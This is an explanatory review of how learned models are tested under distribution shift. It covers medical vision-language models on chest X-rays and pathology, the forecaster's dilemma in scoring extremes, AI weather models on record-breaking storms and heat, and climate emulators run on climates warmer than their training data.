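A model can score above 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions by always giving the same answer. A table of how often it gives each answer would reveal this, and so would balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Any constant answer scores 50% on this measure. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that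 LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, said "yes" to every question it answered about chest X-rays. Its accuracy on whether a finding was present was 59.7%, because "yes" was the more common correct answer, but its balanced accuracy was 50.0%.

### Unanswered questions

On NIH-Chest, GPT-4V answered only 535 of 1,800 queries and got 45 right. That is 8.4% of the queries it answered but 2.5% of all those sent. Random guessing among 15 answers would score 6.7%, so whether the model looks better or worse than guessing depends on the denominator. Han and colleagues reported the higher figure and acknowledged the problem, noting that queries could fail because of usage limits, network faults, or the model's inability to make sense of an unusual image.

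Which figure to use depends on why answers are missing. If a network fault lost queries at random, 8.4% is a fair estimate of the model's accuracy. If the model gave no answer for the hardest images, 8.4% is too high. In use, 8.4% is how often the model's answers are right, and 2.5% is the share of all X-rays it answers correctly.

A tester who doesn't know why answers are missing can report bounds on the score. Counting every missing answer as wrong gives 2.5%, and counting every one as right gives 73%, so this test establishes very little. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) used the same method for pathologists who replied "unsure" when asked whether an image showed a tumour. This affected only seven replies and moved the scores by at most about 7%.

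### Newer multimodal models on medical tests

Models from 2025 and 2026 do better than chance on several comparable tasks, although no test repeats the one from 2023 exactly. The closest test, in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026), uses CAMELYON16, a set of breast cancer slides from two hospitals. For each question, the model must choose which of two images is biologically more similar to a reference image. The correct image shows the same type of tissue from the other hospital, and the wrong one shows a different type from the same hospital. A model that relies on the look of a hospital's slides will therefore score below the 50% expected from guessing.

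Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 73%, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano 59%, and the best specialized pathology model 64%. Part of the general models' advantage came from the prompt, which included an instruction to ignore differences in staining. With a prompt that omitted this instruction, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 70.5% to 66.8%, still above the best specialized model. On lung tissue from three sources, the best general model scored only 59%. Judging similarity is also easier than making a diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues excluded invalid answers from the scores.

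Examples in the prompt can help considerably. *In-Context Learning for Label-Efficient Cancer Image Classification in Oncology* (2025) tested several models on PatchCamelyon, another set of lymph-node patches. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged patches that contain tumour) and recall (the share of tumour patches that the model flags). Zero-shot scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.61, below the 0.67 that a model would get by answering "tumour" every time on a set with equal numbers of patches with and without tumour. With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-4o reached 0.78.

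DALPHIN comes closer to the work of a pathologist. It has 300 cases from six institutions in six countries, and Lems and colleagues keep the correct answers secret so that they cannot leak into training data. They compared models with expert pathologists on six tasks and found no statistically significant difference on four tasks for PathChat+, a specialized model, two for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one for GPT-5. The comparison covered only 115 cases and could have missed moderate differences, so it does not show that the models equalled the experts on those tasks.

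The two general models also tended towards opposite errors. GPT-5 labelled 33.5% of malignant lesions benign and 10.7% of benign lesions malignant, while Gemini's rates were 8.9% and 19.6%. A hospital that used GPT-5 to decide which cases need a closer look would risk missing cancers, while using Gemini would lead to more false alarms.

In an audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 chest X-ray cases, while the open-weight systems tested scored between 50% and 73%. The researchers also swapped the X-ray for one from another patient with the opposite correct answer. Four systems that did use the image still repeated about half of their originally correct answers, although the swap had made those answers wrong. Any hospital with labelled images can run this check.

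For now, labelling a sample of its own cases is a safer way for a hospital to estimate a model's accuracy than doing so without local labels. Wang (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, compared ways of estimating how often a model's answers agree with reference labels at a hospital that contributed nothing to developing the estimate. The ranking of the simple methods changed from one setting to another, and choosing adaptively among seven methods was no improvement.

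### Judging forecasts only after a disaster

Comparing forecasts only for destructive storms that actually happened rewards models that predict such storms too often. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulation in which the best possible forecast scores worse than a deliberately bad one.

Each day's weather Y is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster predicts μ, which is the best forecast. A second always predicts the average, 0. A third, the "extremist", predicts μ + 2.5 every day.

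| Forecast | Average error, all days | Average error, most extreme 5% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, μ | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist, μ + 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all days but the best on extreme days. On a day when Y turns out to be 2, only a third of that value was predictable on average. The best forecast is therefore about 0.67, or 1.33 too low, while the extremist's is about 3.17, or 1.17 too high. This comparison leaves out ordinary days, when the extremist's false alarms occur.

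The problem shrinks as the weather becomes more predictable, and when the noise is low enough, the best forecast also scores best on extreme days. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that the bias also makes a well-calibrated forecast appear, in hindsight, to have underpredicted extreme events.

The remedy is to keep every day in the test but give more weight to the outcomes that matter. For forecasts that state probabilities, Lerch and colleagues recommend scores such as the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (twCRPS):

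$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, y is the actual outcome, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the weight w(z) is 1 above a danger threshold and 0 below it, the score depends only on the forecast probabilities for dangerous values, but it is calculated for every day, so a forecast that gives a high probability of a storm on a calm day is penalized. In the simulation, the best forecast scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

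Many learned weather models forecast a single number, and these forecasts have no equally simple remedy. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a weighted score that rates a forecast on the information it contains rather than on its stated value. A model that is always 3 degrees too cool can therefore score as well as one without that bias. A good score shows that the forecasts could be useful after correction, but it doesn't show that they are reliable without it.

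Holding out the strongest storms from training is still reasonable, as long as the test also includes calmer weather. Medical tests need the same care. In one part of the chest X-ray audit, every image showed the finding being tested, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. A language model given only the question text scored 91.8%.

### Testing against a written specification

A test can be sound in every respect above and still miss the conditions that matter to a particular user. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness tests for 31.4% of them. For another third, the evidence was consistent performance on several datasets, which proves little if nobody knows how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% had been tested on data from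 outside sites.

They propose that developers first write a specification for each task. It should state what may go wrong with the inputs and which measure of performance must hold up when it does. Their example for a system that drafts reports on MRI scans includes:

- scanners from the four largest manufacturers
- differences in contrast, cropping and resolution
- common imaging artefacts, with permission to refuse if the image is too poor
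- conversations of up to 15 turns that compare up to five images
- requests that are off-topic or come with an image that is not an MRI scan

Each item becomes a few measurable tests. Xian and colleagues contrast this with the usual technical approach, which searches for the most damaging change to an input within a mathematical limit, such as a maximum total change in pixel values. That approach can give statistical guarantees, but many of the changes it finds would never occur in a hospital.

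The proposal is sensible, but it has some weaknesses. A specification covers only the problems its writers thought of, and few people would have listed the metal token that helped Zech's networks identify the hospital. The example also describes the system as "extensively tested" under each condition but sets no pass mark, so a system with poor results could still fit the description. Testing each condition separately can miss problems that arise only in combination, such as an artefact that matters only on one manufacturer's scanner. Ten conditions, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, too many to test one by one. A developer who writes the specification also has an incentive to leave out whatever the model does badly.

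A written list at least lets a buyer see what is missing, such as the hospital's own brand of scanner. The other weaknesses are easier to manage if the user helps write the specification and sets the pass marks before seeing any results. Adding a random, unfiltered sample of recent local cases can reveal problems that nobody listed.

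## Forecasting record-breaking weather

Researchers have run an unusually direct test of out-of-support shift in weather forecasting by retraining a model without the strongest storms and then evaluating it on such storms.

### How a learned weather model works

A physics-based weather model solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. A learned model replaces them with a neural network trained on reanalysis, usually the ERA5 dataset from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network takes the state of the atmosphere x at time t and predicts the state a fixed interval later:

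$$\hat{x}(t + \Delta t) = M(x(t), \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and Δt is usually six or twelve hours. FourCastNet, an early model of this type from NVIDIA, describes the atmosphere with 20 variables on a quarter-degree global grid. To forecast five days ahead, it takes 20 six-hour steps and uses each prediction as the input for the next. Learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones but still depend on them. As *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out, physics-based models help produce the reanalysis used for training and generally supply the starting state for each forecast.

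Record-breaking weather obeys the same laws of motion as other weather, so a physics-based model's equations still apply. A learned model is trained on only a few decades of past weather, and an event stronger than anything in those decades is out-of-support. But the training data cover the whole globe, so weather that is unprecedented in one country may resemble past weather in another. Much of the disagreement about learned models and extremes stems from the difference between events that are unprecedented locally and those that are unprecedented globally.

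### Retraining a model without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from FourCastNet's 1979–2015 training data. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure, since stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics roughly indicates a storm of Category 3 or above, and a pressure below 970 hPa roughly indicates a storm of Category 5, the highest.

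The team prepared five training sets and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four GPUs.

| Training data | What the team removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | 25% of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good |
| No strong cyclones | All times with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also 25% | Barely below 980 hPa |
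| None in the Western Pacific | The same, for that basin only | Below 970 hPa for many storms there |
| None in the North Atlantic | The same, for that basin only | Below 970 hPa for many storms there |

The test covered 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each network made 51 forecasts of each storm, each from a slightly different starting state, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

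When the training data contained no strong cyclones, the predicted storms intensified for about a day, then much more slowly once the real storm approached 988 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than that, the predicted storm weakened. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full or randomly reduced data reached Category 5 strength. All 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones first showed Lee weakening, and they kept its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster using them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and would have seen the agreement among the forecasts as a reason to be confident.

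The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of Category 5 storms, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. Randomly removing the same amount of data did no harm, so the smaller training set was not the cause.

The reduced training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. These did not help with tropical cyclones, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. Condensing water vapour powers tropical cyclones, and their winds strengthen as their pressure falls, whereas low pressure outside the tropics often occurs with light winds. Low pressures in the training data could therefore help only if they occurred in similar weather.

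Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. When the team removed strong cyclones from only one basin, the networks forecast intensification for every test storm in that basin. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, these forecasts were about as good as those from networks trained on the full data.

This is strong evidence against extrapolation, but it covers only one model and one type of extreme. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect newer models to have the same limit because those models learn in the same way, but note that other extremes, such as heatwaves, need their own experiments.

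### Records broken in 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on records broken after 2017. They defined the records as the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, for each calendar month at each land point outside Antarctica. In 2020, the data broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. Each grid point and time is counted separately, so a single heatwave can contribute thousands.

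The study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over the whole year, the learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). GraphCast and FuXi also had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, especially the shortest. The learned models also predicted too few records. Results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

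The learned models' underestimates grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old record. This bias was much smaller in HRES. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Two papers from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. The three learned models each give a single forecast, and a model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If winds of 10 and 50 metres per second are equally likely, its best forecast is 30, which is far too low if the wind reaches 50. HRES simulates one possible future, so it can forecast 50. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set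 of forecasts from slightly different starting states. When heat records were broken, HRES was above that average more than 80% of the time, so averaging makes extremes look milder in physics-based forecasts too.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) add that a growing underestimate can come from selecting cases because an extreme was observed, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. This effect is weaker for temperatures two days ahead, which are fairly predictable, so it may explain only part of the bias. Zhang and colleagues also compared GraphCast with HRES on cases where both forecast a record, which avoids selecting by outcome, and HRES still did better.

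The choice of reference data also affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues scored the main learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational data. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored all the models against each dataset. On temperature records two days ahead, the learned models were more accurate than HRES against ERA5 but less accurate against the operational data. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence that these learned models underestimate records is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

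### The 2024 rainfall in Dubai

In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as in the region's most extreme event in the training data. GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). The review reports the explanation that the training data contained similar events in other regions. Forecasting an event this way is called translocation, to distinguish it from extrapolation. In an article about their cyclone experiment, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues link translocation to their finding that training on strong storms in one ocean helps with forecasts in another.

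The Dubai forecast is therefore compatible with the failure on Category 5 storms. Dubai's rain was new to the region, but similar rain had fallen elsewhere, while the retrained networks' training data contained no strong tropical cyclones from any region. The forecast doesn't show that a learned model could predict rain heavier than any in its global training data.

The records that Zhang and colleagues studied probably include both kinds of event. A temperature that breaks the March record at one place may be normal there in April, or normal in March a few hundred kilometres away. Many learned models also scale each variable by its global average and spread, so a local record may not be an unusual input. These records are therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than the cyclone experiment, and a model could forecast them well without being able to extrapolate.

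Before relying on a learned model to forecast an unprecedented local event, a user should look for similar events anywhere in the training data. The events should be similar in their whole weather pattern, because training examples that matched only in pressure did not help FourCastNet.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer learned models produce ensembles, which can give a record some probability even when their average forecast falls short of it. Wessel and colleagues tested the operational versions of two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not).

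| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 39–45% | – |
| ECMWF, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, lowered the physics-based ensemble's miss rate to the level of the learned models, so many of the ensemble's misses came from correctable errors in its average and spread. At weather stations, the learned models still had better Brier scores, but about half of the heat records exceeded every one of their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. The learned models' advantage was inconsistent when measured against ERA5.

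Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble, also for 2022. They used a version of the threshold-weighted score that Lerch and colleagues recommend, with thresholds at and beyond the old records. In forecasts two days ahead, the learned models scored 18–34% better than ECMWF's for heat at the old record and 55–62% better at two local standard deviations above it.

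This looks like successful extrapolation, but the evidence at the higher threshold is weak. Only 28 combinations of place and time exceeded it, and the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Three of the four learned models did worse than the ensemble on those 28 cases and scored better overall only because they gave fewer false alarms. For extreme cold, all four did better than the ensemble both overall and on the events that occurred. For wind, three did better than the ensemble two days ahead, but only one still did better at the highest threshold ten days ahead.

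Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted heat records too rarely, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted extreme heat beyond the records too often. The two studies used different thresholds, grids and reference data, so the size of the learned models' lead is uncertain.

Probabilistic learned models now look at least as useful for forecasting record heat as ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble from 2022. Neither study removed extremes from the training data, so, as Wessel and colleagues acknowledge, it is still unclear whether the models can extrapolate.

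### Newer models on tropical cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. For the 2025 season, it compared ECMWF's ensemble with the operational GenCast and with FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. FGN gave a storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, and GenCast did so for 78%.

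Both learned models underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, and their ensembles were often too narrow. The physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%.

The training data contained strong cyclones, so this weakness is not necessarily a failure to extrapolate. Developers pretrained both models on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, then fine-tuned them on ECMWF's operational data, which have stronger storms. The models' wind and pressure forecasts were still closer to ERA5. This suggests that a bias from pretraining survived fine-tuning, although Chalumeau and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The models did learn how wind and pressure are related, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in the operational data.

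### What broad pretraining adds

Microsoft's Aurora is closer to a foundation model in the usual sense. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, pretrained it on more than a million hours of forecasts, reanalyses and climate simulations, then fine-tuned it for weather, air pollution and ocean waves. Adding more varied datasets to pretraining improved its predictions, especially of extreme values. For weather on a 0.1-degree grid, the pretrained model was on average 25% better than one trained from scratch. Pretraining therefore helps with weather in general when fine-tuning data are limited, but this comparison doesn't measure performance on unprecedented events separately.

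Aurora's results on individual storms are harder to interpret. Of four learned models tested on Storm Ciarán, which hit north-west Europe in 2023, only Aurora forecast the sudden rise in maximum wind. But its grid was finer than the others', and a finer grid can capture stronger peaks. Aurora also predicted cyclone tracks better than several agencies' official forecasts. This is weak evidence of extrapolation, because the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare, and FourCastNet predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms without having trained on any.

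Pretraining on climate simulations could still help models forecast record-breaking weather, because simulations can contain stronger events than the historical data. The benefit would come from having such events in the training data rather than from extrapolation. To test this, researchers could remove strong storms from the reanalysis and train Aurora with and without simulated ones.

Any such test should include direct measurements. *MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) compared forecasts from seven learned models, including Aurora, with measurements from 458 Indian weather stations. Errors in temperature and wind were 15–45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast, the three models checked against rain gauges, also underpredicted heavy rain.

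### Generating the missing extremes

If a model can't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, developers can try adding strong storms to its training data. Giving more weight to rare events already in the data would not be enough, because the missing events have no examples there.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, turn ordinary hurricanes into extreme ones by making small changes to the starting state of a forecast. They use NeuralGCM, a model that combines a physics solver with learned corrections, and search for the state that minimizes

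$$J = (z - g)^2 + \alpha_i D + \alpha_t S$$

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the desired storm by comparing the height z of a pressure surface at a chosen place with a target g. D measures the change to the starting temperatures, and S measures abrupt changes in the first hour of the forecast. The weights α_i and α_t control how strongly the search penalizes D and S.

Hurricane Fiona headed north to Canada in 2022. The search found changes that made the simulated storm turn west instead, towards the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States. The simulated storm's pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Hurricane Sandy, which took a similar path in 2012. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size produced a storm close to this one. The method doesn't estimate the new storm's probability, and the grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core.

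A second approach is to train a model to generate storms. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues trained StormGen on hourly rainfall in south-east Texas (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026). In one test, they withheld 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions were within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall.

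StormGen therefore produced storms beyond its training data, which seems to contradict the result for FourCastNet. But StormGen's task was easier in one respect, because it received the storm's opening rainfall and a setting that specified an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict that a storm will become extreme. The withheld storms may also have combined durations and intensities that appeared separately in StormGen's training data.

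Rare-event sampling uses a physics-based model to generate the extremes and a learned one to decide where to look. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, use it to study heatwaves:

1. Run 400 simulations in parallel with a physics-based climate model.
2. At regular intervals, use a learned model to forecast which simulations are heading towards a heatwave.
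3. Copy the promising simulations and stop some of the others.
4. Correct for the copying when calculating probabilities. If one simulation becomes four, for instance, each copy counts for a quarter.

With 400 simulations, the method accurately estimated how often heatwaves occur, even those expected once in tens of thousands of years. The same number of ordinary simulations gave reliable estimates only for heatwaves expected at least once every 50 years or so. The method produced examples of a once-in-10,000-year heatwave with about a hundredth of the usual computation.

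On its own, the learned model gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves expected about once a decade. It still worked as a guide because it only had to rank the simulations. Lancelin and colleagues used a simplified climate model with a stable climate, so these frequencies do not describe the real world. They suggest using the generated heatwaves to train learned models, but have not tested whether this improves forecasts.

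### Adding physics to the model

Developers can also build physical laws into a learned model, but the cyclone experiment gives reason for caution about how much this would help. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, winds in a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

The left side is the inward force due to pressure, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a pressure surface and r is the distance from the centre. The right side contains the centrifugal and Coriolis forces on a wind of speed V, where f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, about equally whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The imbalance therefore doesn't explain the failure on Category 5 storms, and enforcing balance might not fix those forecasts.

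Using learned and physics-based models for different parts of the forecast may be more promising. The review of extreme-weather forecasts describes a test on the July 2023 floods in North China, in which a regional physics-based model calculated the rainfall. When the weather at the edges of its region came from Pangu-Weather instead of a physics-based global model, forecasts of 400 mm of rain were useful up to 8.5 days ahead instead of 3. One flood is little evidence, but the combination makes sense because Pangu-Weather supplied only the large-scale weather, which often resembles the training data even during an extreme event, and the physics-based model calculated the exceptional rain.

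## Simulating climates warmer than the training data

A climate emulator is a learned model that imitates a physics-based climate model, or the observed climate, with far less computation. Some emulators calculate climate variables, such as monthly temperature and rainfall, directly from greenhouse gases and other drivers. Others simulate decades of weather step by step, and users calculate averages, trends and extremes from the result.

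ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a step-by-step model (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024). Its network has 450 million parameters and moves the atmosphere forward six hours at a time on a one-degree grid. The user supplies a starting state and the conditions that drive the climate, including sea surface temperature, sea ice and carbon dioxide concentration. ACE2 simulates about 1,500 years per day, compared with about 11 for SHiELD, the physics-based model that one version of ACE2 imitates.

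A ten-day forecast depends mostly on the starting state, because the ocean and the carbon dioxide concentration hardly change in ten days. Over decades the starting state stops mattering, and a model must predict how the statistics of the weather respond as the ocean and carbon dioxide change. Training does not measure this response directly. ACE2 trains on predictions only two six-hour steps ahead, and a version with smaller errors at that range may simulate the long-term climate less accurately. ACE2's developers therefore also run multi-year simulations during training and keep the version that simulates the climate best.

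Nobody can check an emulator against observations of a future climate. The historical record contains a single course of warming, in which greenhouse gases, aerosols and ocean temperatures all changed together. Researchers can instead test the emulator on simulated futures from a physics-based model that were held out of training. But as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* points out, a good result shows that the emulator matches that model, not that it matches the Earth's climate, and physics-based models disagree about how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause.

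### Training on the past alone

*ClimaX* (2023) introduced a foundation model for weather and climate, and gave better generalization under distribution shift as one reason for pretraining. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ClimaX stays accurate in a future unlike anything in its training data, and compared it with two simpler networks, U-Net and ConvLSTM. Each model predicted monthly temperature and precipitation from carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and soot.

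The training data were simulations of 1850 to 2014 from two physics-based models, EC-Earth3 and MPI-ESM1-2-HR. The team measured each network's error on months held out from the same period, then on simulations of 2015 to 2100 under low and under very high emissions. The table shows how much the error changed under very high emissions.

| Variable and simulated climate | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
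|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, EC-Earth3 | −3.92% | −4.57% | +8.18% |
| Temperature, MPI-ESM1-2-HR | −2.69% | −3.37% | +6.27% |
| Precipitation, EC-Earth3 | +7.15% | +6.74% | +8.44% |
| Precipitation, MPI-ESM1-2-HR | +4.72% | +3.53% | +6.85% |

ClimaX had the lowest error in every test, before and after the shift, but its error rose by the largest percentage. For example, its precipitation error for EC-Earth3 rose from 0.793 to 0.860. Agana Navarro and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and stability. But ClimaX is still the best choice of the three. The same absolute rise in error is also a larger percentage for a model that starts with a smaller error.

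The more serious problem is that none of the three models had learned the task well. Their errors were between 0.8 and 1.1 even on familiar conditions, whereas well-tuned emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3. They had little accuracy to lose, which may be why eighty-five years of extreme emissions changed their errors by less than 9%, and why U-Net and ConvLSTM appeared to get slightly better at temperature. Agana Navarro and colleagues suggest another reason for the apparent improvement, that strong, steady warming is easier to predict than the ups and downs of the past.

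The study also cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because ClimaX differs from the other two networks in architecture as well, and the study did not include a ClimaX trained from scratch. ClimaX's pretraining data also included simulations of the historical period from the same family of climate models. The safest reading is that precipitation predictions degrade more than temperature predictions under this shift, and that ClimaX was still affected despite its pretraining on past climates.

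Most published tests are easier, because the emulators have trained on simulated futures. *Towards Unified Diffusion Models for Multi-Model Climate Emulation at Scale* (2025) uses nine physics-based climate models. It trains an emulator on past and future simulations from six of them and only past simulations from the other three, then tests it on those three models' future simulations. This fairly tests whether an emulator can transfer a known scenario to another climate model. But the training data already includes six models' simulations of a strongly warmed world, so the test contains domain contamination and cannot show how the emulator would perform under warming beyond its training data.

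As with CLIP, this becomes a problem when someone uses the emulator for a combination of conditions that the simulations did not include. It does not affect users who only need a fast imitation of existing climate models under the conditions covered.

### Two causes that rose together

ACE2 is an example of how simulating a warmer climate can go wrong. It was trained on data from roughly the past 80 years, during which the ocean warmed and carbon dioxide increased. Given the historical ocean temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, it closely reproduces the rise in global temperature.

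Watt-Meyer and colleagues then held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level and let the ocean warm as observed. The air near the surface should still warm, because the ocean heats it, but the stratosphere should stop cooling. ACE2's stratosphere did stop cooling, but the model missed much of the warming near the surface. In a similar test with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, the SHiELD-trained version warmed by only about 0.3 K (0.3°C) between 1980 and 2020.

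The error is much larger in a standard climate experiment that warms only the ocean, by 4 K. In ACE2, the air over the ocean warms only slightly, and the land cools.

A simple linear model shows how an emulator can fit the past and still get this so wrong. Let S be the warming of the ocean and C the rise in carbon dioxide, in units chosen so that C equals S throughout the training data. Suppose that the temperature over land changes by

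$$\Delta T_{\text{land}} = aS + bC$$

Since S and C are always equal in training, the data determine only the sum a + b. The values below are invented, and both rows fit the training data perfectly.

| | a | b | Past warming (S = 1, C = 1) | Ocean alone (S = 4, C = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real climate | 1.4 | 0.1 | +1.5 K | +5.6 K |
| Emulator | −0.2 | 1.7 | +1.5 K | −0.8 K |

A warmer ocean without more carbon dioxide is therefore an out-of-support shift. The short time step adds to the problem, since neither ocean temperature nor carbon dioxide changes noticeably in six hours. The theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues implies that, in a linear model like this one, the starting weights would determine how the sum is split between the two inputs. Pretraining could therefore help if its data included cases where the two inputs vary separately, which more historical data would not add.

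The version of ACE2 trained on the ERA5 reanalysis has the same problem. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* that it reproduces recent trends in temperature and in the jet streams through its carbon dioxide input, whereas in physics-based models these trends come mainly from ocean temperatures. Checking only the trends would not reveal this difference.

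Leaving carbon dioxide out of the inputs does not solve the problem either. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned models whose developers had to train them on reanalysis, in most cases from 1979 to 2014 only, without carbon dioxide as an input. The organizers excluded it because it rises so steadily that a model can infer the date from it and learn when particular events, such as large El Niños, occurred. But ocean temperature has a similar trend, so a model can use it as a substitute for the missing greenhouse gases, whether or not the ocean is the cause.

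The eight models simulated the historical climate about as well as a physics-based one. Some, including a newer version of ACE2, underestimated the warming from 2015 to 2024, a period outside their training data. When the researchers raised ocean temperatures by 2 K and 4 K, the models' responses diverged. Baxter and colleagues found that even for 1981 to 2014, temperature and moisture trends varied two to six times as much among such models as among physics-based ones.

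### Between the trained climates and outside them

The next model in the family, ACE2-SOM, trained on much warmer climates. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, connected ACE2 to a simple "slab" ocean, a single layer of water whose surface temperature T_s follows

$$\rho C h\,\frac{\partial T_s}{\partial t} = F_{\text{net}} + Q$$

Here ρ and C are the density and specific heat of water, h is the depth of the layer, F_net is the heat it receives from the atmosphere, and Q is the heat that currents bring in. In a layer 50 metres deep, an extra watt per square metre warms the water by about 0.16 K in a year, so the ocean responds slowly.

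ACE2-SOM's training data came from SHiELD simulations with one, two and four times the 1997 concentration of carbon dioxide, each after the climate had settled. When tested at three times the concentration, which was absent from the training data, the model closely reproduced the average temperature and rainfall, with errors 74% and 70% smaller than those of a coarser version of SHiELD. It also reproduced most of the increase in extreme rain.

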